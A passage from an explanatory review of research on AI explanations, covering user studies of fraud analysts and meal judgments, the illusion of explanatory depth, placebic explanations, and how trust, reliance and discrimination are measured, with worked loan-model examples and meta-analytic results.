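The benefit disappeared. Analysts lost 8.9 per cent of the possible revenue when they saw only the model's score, 9.7 to 11.6 per cent with three real explanation methods, and 9.0 per cent with explanations that listed random inputs, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The real explanations increased the time per case from 51 seconds to between 58 and 67, and made analysts more confident in their decisions.

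Accuracy would have been a misleading measure. Someone who approved every purchase would have been right about 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, but would have let through all the fraud. Analysts using the explanation method LIME had the highest accuracy of any condition and also the largest loss. Because Amarasinghe and colleagues changed several things at once, nobody can tell which change removed the benefit. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the comparison.

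Which explanation helps people more may depend on how often the AI is wrong. In the meal experiment, when the AI was correct, people were right 78 per cent of the time with the photographs and 81 per cent with the ingredients. That difference was too small to be reliable, but the figures below assume that it was real and that people would behave the same way whatever the AI's error rate. If the AI erred on 5 per cent of meals, people would be right 77 per cent of the time with the photographs and 79 per cent with the ingredients. If it erred on half, they would be right about 71 per cent of the time with the photographs and 65 per cent with the ingredients. The two explanations would do equally well at an error rate of about 17 per cent.

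Participants who judged the meals without any AI were right 46 per cent of the time. With its advice they reached 68 per cent, and with advice and explanations 74 per cent. Comparing only the first and last groups would have made the explanations appear to add 28 percentage points, when they added six. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known study of anaesthetists for making this kind of comparison, between doctors who had both a model and its explanations and doctors who had neither. It also helps to know how accurate the AI is alone. A participant who accepted all of its advice on the meals would have scored 75 per cent.

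Explanations can do little to help people who already know the answers. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the fraud model may have picked up the same signals as the analysts, so its score gave them no new information.

Suh and colleagues object that many studies recruit students to stand in for pilots, doctors or security specialists. In the fraud audit, professionals were about 12 per cent faster on a typical case, but their accuracy, confidence and ratings of clarity didn't differ reliably from the other participants'. This is weak support for using amateurs, because the audit included only five professionals and the comparison doesn't show whether explanations affected both groups in the same way.

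Buçinca and colleagues paid a flat $5 to each person who judged the meals, so participants lost no money by accepting bad advice. If effort explains the results, a bonus for correct answers might make people study the explanations more closely, as thinking aloud seemed to. The researchers didn't vary the payment, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reviewed 220 user studies and found that most gave no reason for their sample size. Having each participant judge more cases doesn't make up for having too few participants. Amarasinghe and colleagues collected 500 decisions in each condition from three analysts, which is plenty to measure how those three behave but not enough to show how much analysts in general differ.

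A study participant who calls an explanation "clear" may mean that the chart is easy to read, that the output makes sense, or that the model makes sense. A single question can't distinguish these meanings. The seminar participants recommended asking several questions about perceived understanding and also testing what people actually understood.

Researchers should also check that an explanation is faithful before they show it to anyone. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that most studies don't do this, and warns that they may be measuring a placebo effect. The fraud study controlled for this well by including random explanations. Analysts rated the information on the screen much lower when the explanations were random, so they could tell something was wrong, yet their decisions were no worse than with real explanations.

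### Replacing the participants

A common objection to experiments with people is that they cost too much and their results apply too little beyond the setting tested. The cost depends on who takes part. Buçinca and colleagues paid their online participants less than $1,000 in total for the first run of both experiments, but fraud analysts and doctors are expensive and hard to recruit. As a result, researchers usually test only a few methods, often the most popular ones.

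Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose a way to screen explanations before testing them on people. They train a program on the same information that participants would see and have it answer the same questions. If it does much better with one explanation than another, the first probably contains more of the information needed for the task. In their tests, when the program was much more accurate with one explanation than another, people were too. The program isn't subject to human biases or boredom, so its results can't show whether people would use the information.

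Language models can also take the place of human participants. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, tried seven models and reproduced most of the conclusions of one user study, though some models matched people better than others. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, tried 14 models on adapted versions of five published studies. The average correlation between the models' results and people's was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

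That figure is easier to reach by chance than it may seem, because three of the five studies compared only three conditions, which can be ranked in six ways. A random ranking would exactly match people's ranking one time in six and correlate positively with it half the time. Still, the models beat chance overall, since all 14 had a positive average correlation across the five studies.

Kenny and colleagues also explain when a simulated ranking can be trusted. Let *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ be people's average results with two explanations, and *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ the model's errors in estimating them. The model is certain to put the explanations in the right order if

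|*ε*₁ − *ε*₂| < |*μ*₁ − *μ*₂|

Simulated participants are most reliable when one explanation is much better than another, because the gap between the explanations is then larger than the difference between the errors in simulating each one. They are least reliable for close comparisons, where a researcher most needs the experiment. They also fail when the model simulating them can do the task unaided. Kenny and colleagues left one text task out of their main results because the models were so accurate without help. The researchers recommend simulation as a complement to testing people.

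Another proposal is to have language models judge explanations directly, as in *XAI-Arena* (2026). The models seem to do best when the question has a checkable answer. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), model judges read explanations of refused requests and rated whether changing the facts an explanation named would get the request allowed. The best judge rated a valid explanation above an invalid one about 97 per cent of the time. When it rated only overall quality, the figure fell to 89 per cent.

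Language models are less dependable judges on matters of taste. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), they judged about 90 per cent of explanations of software failures to be brief enough, while people judged 58 per cent to be. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found no significant correlation between three model judges and a user study, and one judge's ratings of trustworthiness were unrelated to those of the other two. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people disagreed with each other much more than the language models did. A panel of similar models would miss those differences between readers, which a designer may need to know about.

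### How far one result reaches

Critics are right that the results of user studies are local, partly because how well an explanation works can depend on the user, the task and the model. If a bank finds that its loan officers catch more mistakes with counterfactuals than with attributions, it has learned which of those explanations works better for similar officers on that kind of application. It hasn't learned whether the officers would still do better with counterfactuals if the model became more accurate. Schuff and colleagues argue that explanation quality can be assessed objectively within a group of similar readers, but that each assessment applies only to the group it covers.

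A single study can provide stronger evidence against a general claim than for one. The fraud audit is good evidence against the assumption that a better deletion score always means a clearer explanation, but it doesn't establish that Shapley values never improve decisions. The meal experiment shows that people can prefer the wrong explanation, but it doesn't show that photographs are better than lists in general.

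Broader claims need the same result from different people and tasks. Both fraud studies found that explanations raised confidence without detectably improving decisions, and the audit extended this finding to credit, income and health data. But both fraud studies involved Feedzai researchers and used feature attributions for tabular data. The finding is fairly well supported for people reviewing risk scores with feature-attribution charts. These studies did not test whether it holds for a patient reading a written explanation or a programmer reading a reasoning trace.

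## Understanding and the feeling of understanding

In both fraud studies, explanations made people more confident without detectably improving their decisions. Explanations can also make readers feel that they know how a model works even though they can't predict what it will do next. To detect this, researchers have to measure what readers can do separately from how much they feel they understand.

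### Three tests of understanding

Ylikoski (2009) argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science* that understanding is an ability rather than an experience. People who understand something know what depends on what, so they can work out what would happen if conditions changed. Other things being equal, their understanding is deeper when they can predict a wider range of cases more precisely.

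We can test this ability on the loan model, whose score is twice the income band plus the savings band:

1. Predict a new case. An applicant with income 4 and savings 2 should score 10.
2. Predict the effect of a change. Our applicant, with income 3 and savings 5, scored 11. If her savings fell to 3, she would score 9.
3. Spot a fault. Suppose the bank's software records an empty savings box as 9. An applicant with income 1 who left the box empty would score 11, as high as our applicant. Someone who understands the model should notice that an income of 1 accounts for only 2 of those points.

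The first two are tests of simulatability, and researchers call them forward and counterfactual simulation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues scored people on forward simulation with

simulation error = |*m* − *u*|

where *m* is the model's output and *u* is the person's guess at it. Someone who guessed 12 for the first applicant would have an error of 2.

An explanation can help with one of these tests but not another. A reader who has only the counterfactual "With savings of 2 the score would have been 8" can pass the second test by assuming that every band of savings counts equally, but not the first, because she doesn't know how income affects the score. For the applicant with the empty box, the feature attribution would be −2 for income and +8 for savings. A loan officer who saw +8 beside an empty box would have good reason to suspect a fault, even if he couldn't predict the next applicant's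 score.

People can also pass a simulation test without understanding the model. If a model is usually right about who will repay a loan, someone who is good at judging borrowers will often match its output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) therefore used cases on which the model was right only half the time. People can also find a similar past case and copy its output. To make this harder, *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, tests predictions on inputs that differ from the examples provided.

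### The illusion of explanatory depth

Perceived understanding is how well people say they understand something, usually on a numbered scale. Ylikoski describes the feeling behind such ratings as a signal that they know enough to stop learning and act. The feeling doesn't give people direct access to what they know, so it can be too strong or too weak. An applicant who reads "income +2, savings +4" may feel that she understands her score until she tries to work out how a pay rise would change it.

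In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people easily overestimate their understanding of how things work, an effect they called the illusion of explanatory depth. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the effect, their participants learned a seven-point scale and used it to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items work, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell along the way, and many were surprised by how little they knew. People were much more accurate when judging their knowledge of facts (such as capital cities), procedures (such as how to cook pasta) and stories.

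Ylikoski lists four causes that Rozenblit and Keil suggested, and all of them could affect readers of AI explanations:

- People confuse what they can see with what they remember. A chart may seem familiar while it is on the screen, but a reader may be unable to use it once it has gone.
- People who understand something at a general level assume that they also understand the details. Someone who knows that a model uses credit history may feel that they know how it uses it.
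- An explanation has no obvious end point, so people can't easily check whether theirs is complete. By contrast, they either can or can't name the capital of Peru.
- People rarely have to explain how things work, so they get little practice and little feedback.

The question "How does it work?" is also ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A loan officer who knows which scores to approve could honestly report a good understanding of the scoring system while knowing nothing about the formula. According to the essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also believe they know something because they could easily look it up or ask an AI, and such illusions are likely to grow as information becomes easier to get.

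*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand other things. In the first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one, and rated all six again. Ratings fell for the explained device and for the others. Two further experiments, which added a comparison group that explained nothing, found the same effect. Researchers usually assume that ratings fall because explaining reveals specific gaps in people's knowledge, but failing to explain a zipper can apparently also make people doubt their knowledge in general. A lower rating is therefore weak evidence about how well someone understands a particular model, and researchers also need to test what the person can do.

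### A feeling that stops the search

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argues that the feeling of understanding is poor evidence that an explanation is true. Galen presumably found it satisfying to attribute melancholy to black bile, and alchemists must have felt that their theories made sense. Darwin also called his account of natural selection "so satisfactory", but his account was correct. Trout attributes the feeling partly to overconfidence and partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once we know what happened, that we could have predicted it. Hindsight bias may be a particular problem with post-hoc explanations of AI. Our applicant learns that she scored 11 before she reads the reasons, so the score may seem more predictable than it was.

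Trout also warns that the feeling can be so comforting that people stop looking for a better explanation. In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people with limited time use a sense of clarity as a sign that they can stop thinking about something, so anyone who can produce that sense artificially can get them to stop too soon. A bank that wanted fewer complaints could give an applicant an explanation that feels complete but leaves out the reason they would have contested.

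Irrelevant information can also make an explanation more satisfying. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some with logically irrelevant neuroscience added. The added neuroscience made explanations, especially bad ones, more satisfying to members of the public and to students in a neuroscience course, but not to experts. Technical details about an AI model might affect its users in the same way, though the researchers didn't test this.

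Ylikoski accepts that the feeling is unreliable but thinks Trout's argument is vulnerable because it relies on research into general overconfidence, whose methods other psychologists have criticised. Keil's experiments, by contrast, measured overconfidence about explanations specifically. Ylikoski also sees a use for the feeling. Complete understanding would take enormous effort, so people need some signal that they know enough, and the pleasure of satisfying their curiosity encourages them to learn.

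### The illusion in a loan model

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) applies this research to an AI system much like the bank's. Participants played private lenders on a website where people apply for loans. A model with seven inputs predicted each applicant's risk of default. A table of 16 applicants showed how much each input had raised or lowered the predicted risk, with the inputs coloured red or blue according to their SHAP values. Participants could load more applicants or invent one and see the model's prediction.

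Forty people took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online. They rated their understanding at several stages on a seven-point scale. A rating of 1 meant knowing which inputs the model used, 4 meant understanding their relative importance, and 7 meant understanding the exact effect of each value and how the inputs interact.

| Stage | Average rating with a moderator | Average rating online |
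|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | Not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a prediction test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised online participants' ratings of their own understanding. Those ratings barely changed when participants wrote about the model and took the test, and dropped substantially only when they saw their results. People on the video calls lowered their ratings earlier, when they had to write an explanation. They had also spent about ten minutes exploring the table, compared with less than four online. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining a model to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people willing to make the effort.

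The test had eight questions. Six asked for the range of the model's predicted risk, and two asked which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk. Participants with a moderator answered an average of 2.85 questions correctly, and those online answered 2.66. Guessing would have produced about 1.86 correct answers. Participants had learned something about the model, but not enough to predict its output well.

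The mismatch between ratings and test scores is hard to interpret. Someone could know the relative importance of the inputs, and so deserve a rating of 4, without being able to place an applicant's risk in the right range. Part of the final drop in ratings may also reflect the general loss of confidence that Meyers and colleagues found, since online participants who got five of the eight questions right still tended to lower their ratings. Because everyone saw the explanations before taking the test, the experiment can't show whether the explanations improved actual understanding. It does show that they raised perceived understanding, and that online participants didn't notice how badly they had done until they saw the answers.

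Six participants who thought aloud understood the explanation for each applicant but couldn't tell whether it applied to others, which was one source of the trouble. One concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk, and missed that gender also affected those predictions. The bank's loan model with a bonus would mislead people in the same way, because the same savings contribute 5.5 to one applicant's score and 4 to another's.

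### Explanations without content

People sometimes accept a reason that gives them no information. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if given no reason, and 94 per cent agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93 per cent also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which applies to everyone in the queue.

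In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with a simulated nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT planned meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, which described how the app used age, weight and height to calculate nutritional needs. The other ten saw empty explanations, such as that the app needed these details because the algorithm required them.

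Eight of the ten people given empty explanations agreed that they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six people given real explanations and two given none. Trust ratings were also similar with real and empty explanations, and mostly higher than with none. When the app recommended salad for lunch despite the mother's dislike of it, four people in each of the two groups with explanations chose it, while nobody in the group without explanations did.

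With only ten people per group, these differences are suggestive at best, and Eiband and colleagues didn't test what participants understood. One of the supposedly empty explanations also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result, so they may have responded to the promise rather than to being given a reason.

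Other experiments found that bad explanations can make people trust an AI less. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations, and participants tended towards their own intuitions. Empty explanations may work best where people have little reason to examine them, as in a request to copy five pages. Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, to separate the effect of the content from the effect of being given a reason.

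### Whether ratings predict understanding

Hase and Bansal tested how well people understood two models and asked for their opinions of the explanations. They collected more than 2,100 predictions from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

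In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new cases. Next, they studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again, so any improvement should come from the explanations or from seeing the examples a second time. In the counterfactual test, students saw a case, the model's output and an altered version of the case. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

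The results for the income model, with both tests combined, were:

| Method | What the explanation shows | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights from a simple formula that imitates the model near this case | +11.3 | 5.36 |
| Anchor | A rule that usually leads to this output | +5.0 | 4.99 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case | +1.7 | 4.20 |
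| Decision boundary | Step-by-step changes that would reverse the output | +5.3 | 4.61 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | +0.3 | 5.10 |

Only LIME's improvement was statistically significant, and on film reviews LIME added only about one point. Prototype explanations improved accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.5 points across both models, but didn't help on the forward test. Hase and Bansal suggest that these explanations may help only when people can see them beside the case. The LIME and prototype improvements are both uncertain, because the margins of error were around nine points either way and about one of the 20 comparisons would reach statistical significance by chance.

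One failure involved a review that called a film "bittersweet". Anchor gave that single word as the condition for the model's positive output. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model's output became negative. The explanation didn't cover reviews without the word, so it couldn't help students predict the change. Of the 13 answers students gave to this question after seeing explanations from the various methods, only seven were correct.

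Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. LIME had the highest rating and the largest improvement on the income model, so the ratings were of some use there. But the composite explanations had the second-highest rating and barely improved accuracy. Students may have liked having more information without being able to use it.

Across individual answers on the income model, rating an explanation 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 percentage points. Ratings could therefore have no relationship with accuracy, or a modest but useful one. Hase and Bansal say only that they found no evidence that ratings predict correct answers. That is still a good reason not to rely on ratings alone, including users' ratings of how helpful a reasoning trace is.

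People's stated confidence may also fail to reflect a real improvement in their understanding. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the formula of a two-input model were better at predicting its output, but their confidence in the model's predictions was only 0.25 points higher, on a five-point scale, than that of people who saw an eight-input model without its formula. In a nearly identical second experiment, people who saw the two-input formula again predicted better, but the difference in confidence was not statistically significant. A questionnaire about confidence would have missed most of what people had learned, although confidence in a model isn't the same as perceived understanding.

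A more recent experiment shows how much findings can depend on which test researchers use. For *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026), Röber, Goedhart and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. Some saw no explanation, some saw how important each input was, and some saw a counterfactual with a single value for each changed input. Others saw a counterfactual with a range of values, for example, that any floor area between two limits would have raised the predicted price above some threshold.

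People who saw ranges estimated the true prices better than those without explanations. Röber and colleagues count this as better understanding of the model, but people could have made better estimates just by following the AI's prediction more closely. In the next part of the experiment, a forward simulation test, participants saw new houses without the AI's help and guessed what it would predict. No type of explanation significantly improved their guesses. The explanations had helped people use the AI's predictions, but apparently taught them little about how the AI would behave on new houses.

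The same paper summarises earlier research on single-value counterfactuals. People consistently said they found these explanations useful or satisfying, but only some of the studies found that tested understanding improved.

### When a simple explanation is enough

It matters how satisfying an explanation is, because people can skip one they can't follow, as participants in the meal experiment seem to have done. Even the most faithful account of a model doesn't help someone who stops reading it. The results of Nourani and colleagues also suggest that users may undervalue an accurate system if its explanations make no sense to them.

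A simplified explanation can also provide real understanding. Physicists explain the pressure of a gas by treating its molecules as points that don't attract each other. Both assumptions are false, but the equation based on them predicts the behaviour of thin gases well. Similarly, the two-input explanation of the bank's larger model leaves out 18 inputs but gives the same decision as the model for 80 per cent of applicants. An applicant who learns it can predict most decisions correctly, so by Ylikoski's standard she has some understanding of the model, and she is under an illusion only if she thinks the explanation works for every applicant.

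Philosophers disagree about how much this helps the feeling of understanding. De Regt (2004), in *Discussion Note*, a reply to Trout, rejects the idea that understanding is irrelevant to knowledge and defends a pragmatic account of understanding. This account is compatible with much of Trout's warning, because if understanding partly consists of what people can do with an explanation, researchers still have to check whether they can do it.

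Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, points out that laypeople's explanations are coarse and full of gaps, and that scientists may not be so different. Science still works, which Keil attributes to the ways scientists learn to use other people's understanding. A loan officer can likewise do a good job with a rough idea of the model, if someone at the bank understands it better and the officer knows when to ask.

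The officer therefore needs to know the limits of what he understands. Since every explanation is incomplete, Heck (2026) asks in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* whether scientists must always have such illusions. Heck answers that they can treat their explanations as provisional and use formal models and predictions recorded in advance to expose the gaps. The bank could similarly have officers predict a few scores before they see the answers. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, 85 per cent of participants with a moderator and 69 per cent of those online said the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. These are also self-reports, and Ylikoski notes that research on reading has found it hard to teach people to judge their comprehension accurately.

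## Trust, reliance and whether trust is deserved

A loan officer who only roughly understands the bank's model must still decide, case by case, whether to follow it. Designers often hope that an explanation will persuade the officer to follow it, and increasing trust was one of the two most common goals in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues. But trust in a model that often errs leads to bad decisions, and people don't always act on the trust they report.

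### Attitude, behaviour and the system itself

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and it often accompanies trust, since people tend to use automation they trust and reject automation they don't. But Lee and See stress that trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. An officer who trusts the model may still decide by hand because it takes too long to load, and one who doubts it may follow it because he has 40 applications to finish by five o'clock.

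Trustworthiness, unlike trust, belongs to the system. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes trustworthiness as an objective characteristic and trust as the user's subjective choice. Trust is deserved when it matches what the system can do, which Lee and See call calibration. They use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the system's capabilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty overtrusted a faulty navigation system, which took them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automatic controllers that could have helped them, and rejected them.

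A single level of trust can't be right for a system whose accuracy varies. Suppose the bank's model is right about 95 per cent of salaried applicants but only 60 per cent of self-employed ones. An officer who trusts it equally in both cases trusts it too much or too little for at least one group. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely a person's trust follows such differences.

### Questionnaires, agreement and weight of advice

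Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. People rate how much they agree with statements about the system, often on a seven-point scale, and the researchers average the answers. Questionnaires are cheap and measure the attitude directly, but they don't show what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, points out that someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them.

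The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's final decision matches the AI's answer. It overstates reliance, because someone who never saw the AI's answer would still agree with it whenever both were right. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people therefore decided alone first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their decision, so researchers can count how often they switched.

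When the decision is a number, researchers can also measure how far people moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a loan officer first puts an applicant's risk of default at 20 per cent, the model says 40, and the officer settles on 35. The weight of advice is (35 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.75. A value of 0 means that he ignored the model, and 1 means that he adopted its estimate. The formula is undefined when his first estimate equals the model's, and it doesn't measure whether the advice was good. If 22 per cent of similar applicants default, the officer's first estimate was nearly right, and his high weight of advice means that he relied too much on the model.

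Some newer measures take correctness into account. Raees and Papangelis describe two proposed by Schemmer and colleagues. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. These measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed by coincidence, but they only work if the person decides before seeing the AI's answer, so they can't be used for an officer who sees the score as soon as he opens a file.

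### Why more trust is not success

Suppose the bank's model recommends approving or refusing each loan. Without an explanation, officers accept 75 per cent of its correct recommendations and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. With an explanation, they accept 95 per cent of the correct ones and 85 per cent of the wrong ones. The agreement rate rises, and a questionnaire would probably show more trust too.

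Whether decisions improve depends on the model. Each cell below adds the right answers that officers accept to the wrong answers that they reject, out of 100 cases:

| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 60 + 10 = 70 | 37.5 + 25 = 62.5 |
| With the explanation | 76 + 3 = 79 | 47.5 + 7.5 = 55 |
| Accepting every answer | 80 + 0 = 80 | 50 + 0 = 50 |

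The same explanation, with the same effect on trust, leads to nine more correct decisions in one case and seven and a half fewer in the other. If the model is right in a share *p* of cases, officers gain 20*p* correct decisions per 100 and lose 35(1 − *p*). The gains and losses are equal when *p* is about 0.64, so the explanation helps if the model is more accurate than that and harms if it is less accurate.

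Even with the better model, the gain is calculated as if all mistakes cost the same. In every 100 cases, officers who see the explanation reject 4 right answers instead of 20, but they accept 17 wrong ones instead of 10. If accepting a wrong answer costs more than about 2.3 times as much as rejecting a right one, the explanation leaves the bank worse off. Officers who see it also make slightly more mistakes than if they had accepted all the model's answers.

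### Discrimination and bias

Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates two things that an explanation might change. Discrimination is how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. Bias is how ready they are to accept any answer at all. With *H* as the share of right answers accepted and *F* as the share of wrong answers accepted, the usual formulas are

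discrimination: *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias: *c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that *z*(0.50) = 0 and *z*(0.75) = 0.67. A *d*′ of 0 means that people accept wrong answers as often as right ones. A negative *c* means that they lean towards accepting. The last row of this table adds a second imaginary explanation, one that exposes the model's mistakes:

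| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | −0.34 |
| First explanation | 95% | 85% | 0.61 | −1.34 |
| Second explanation | 90% | 25% | 1.96 | −0.30 |

The first explanation made officers much more willing to accept the model's recommendations but barely changed their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. The second greatly improved that ability and had little effect on their willingness to accept. With the second explanation, officers would make 87 correct decisions in 100 using the better model and 82.5 using the worse one, so the bank would gain from it with either model.

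Subtracting one acceptance rate from the other can exaggerate a loss of discrimination. With the first explanation, the gap shrinks from 25 points to 10, although *d*′ hardly falls. This happens because when people accept nearly everything, both rates are close to 100 per cent and can't differ much. The formulas assume that right and wrong answers vary equally in how convincing they seem, and that both follow a bell curve.

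### What explanations do to acceptance

Bansal and colleagues, in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), ran one of the best-known experiments on this question. About 100 people in each group judged whether beer reviews were positive, while others judged book reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as people working alone. One group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases that supported the answer. Participants earned a bonus for each correct decision, and those judging reviews could earn an extra bonus by beating the AI.

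When judging beer reviews, people were right 82 per cent of the time alone, and the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89 per cent, while those who also saw an explanation of that answer reached 88 per cent. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the answer and confidence alone on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and the admission test, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern fits a greater tendency to accept the AI's answer better than it fits an improved ability to tell whether the answer is right.

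On book reviews, however, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5 per cent on the AI's mistakes. Bansal and colleagues suggest that these mistakes were easy for most people to spot, so participants may have learned to discount the AI. They also found that participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether explanations improved their decisions. On beer reviews, some participants saw explanations written by experts, with a counterargument whenever the AI was unsure. Of these, 70 per cent called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence, but their decisions were not significantly better.

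Explanations written by a language model seem to have a similar effect. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict either whether someone had a high income or whether a student would pass a course. The AI was right about 70 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only its prediction, and others also saw a one-paragraph explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants' accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. They followed the AI more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw none, but the most persuasive explanations seemed to discourage some participants from following it.

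Marusich and colleagues then ran an exploratory analysis that separated the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. Explanations raised acceptance of wrong predictions as much as acceptance of right ones, and sometimes more. The researchers take this as a sign that people became less discerning. However, they compared raw acceptance rates, which can converge even when *d*′ is steady, so the change could also be mostly bias, meaning a general shift toward accepting the AI's predictions.

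Explanations don't reliably fix underuse either. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered difficult questions alone, then saw the AI's answer, then its explanation. Although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, their accuracy was 37.0 per cent alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the answer and 48.8 per cent after seeing the explanation, while their confidence rose.

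### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments. It expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation. People working with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). Including an explanation with the AI's output made no significant difference to either comparison.

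Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, still below the AI's 73 per cent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Discrimination between right and wrong AI answers may therefore come mainly from knowing the subject.

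The same team has since covered generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. As before, people and AI together did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

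That is the most encouraging result for explanations in these analyses, but it doesn't show that they improve discrimination. If an AI is better than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will raise their performance, as the first explanation did in the bank example. Experiments that included explanations may also have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory. The agents could also have misread papers, since the researchers checked only 30 by hand at each stage.

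Explanations seem to be associated with slightly more trust. Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust. They call it "moderate" in one place and "weak" in another. "Weak" is more accurate, because a correlation of that size accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust. Results varied a lot between studies, and the correlation doesn't show whether the systems deserved the trust.

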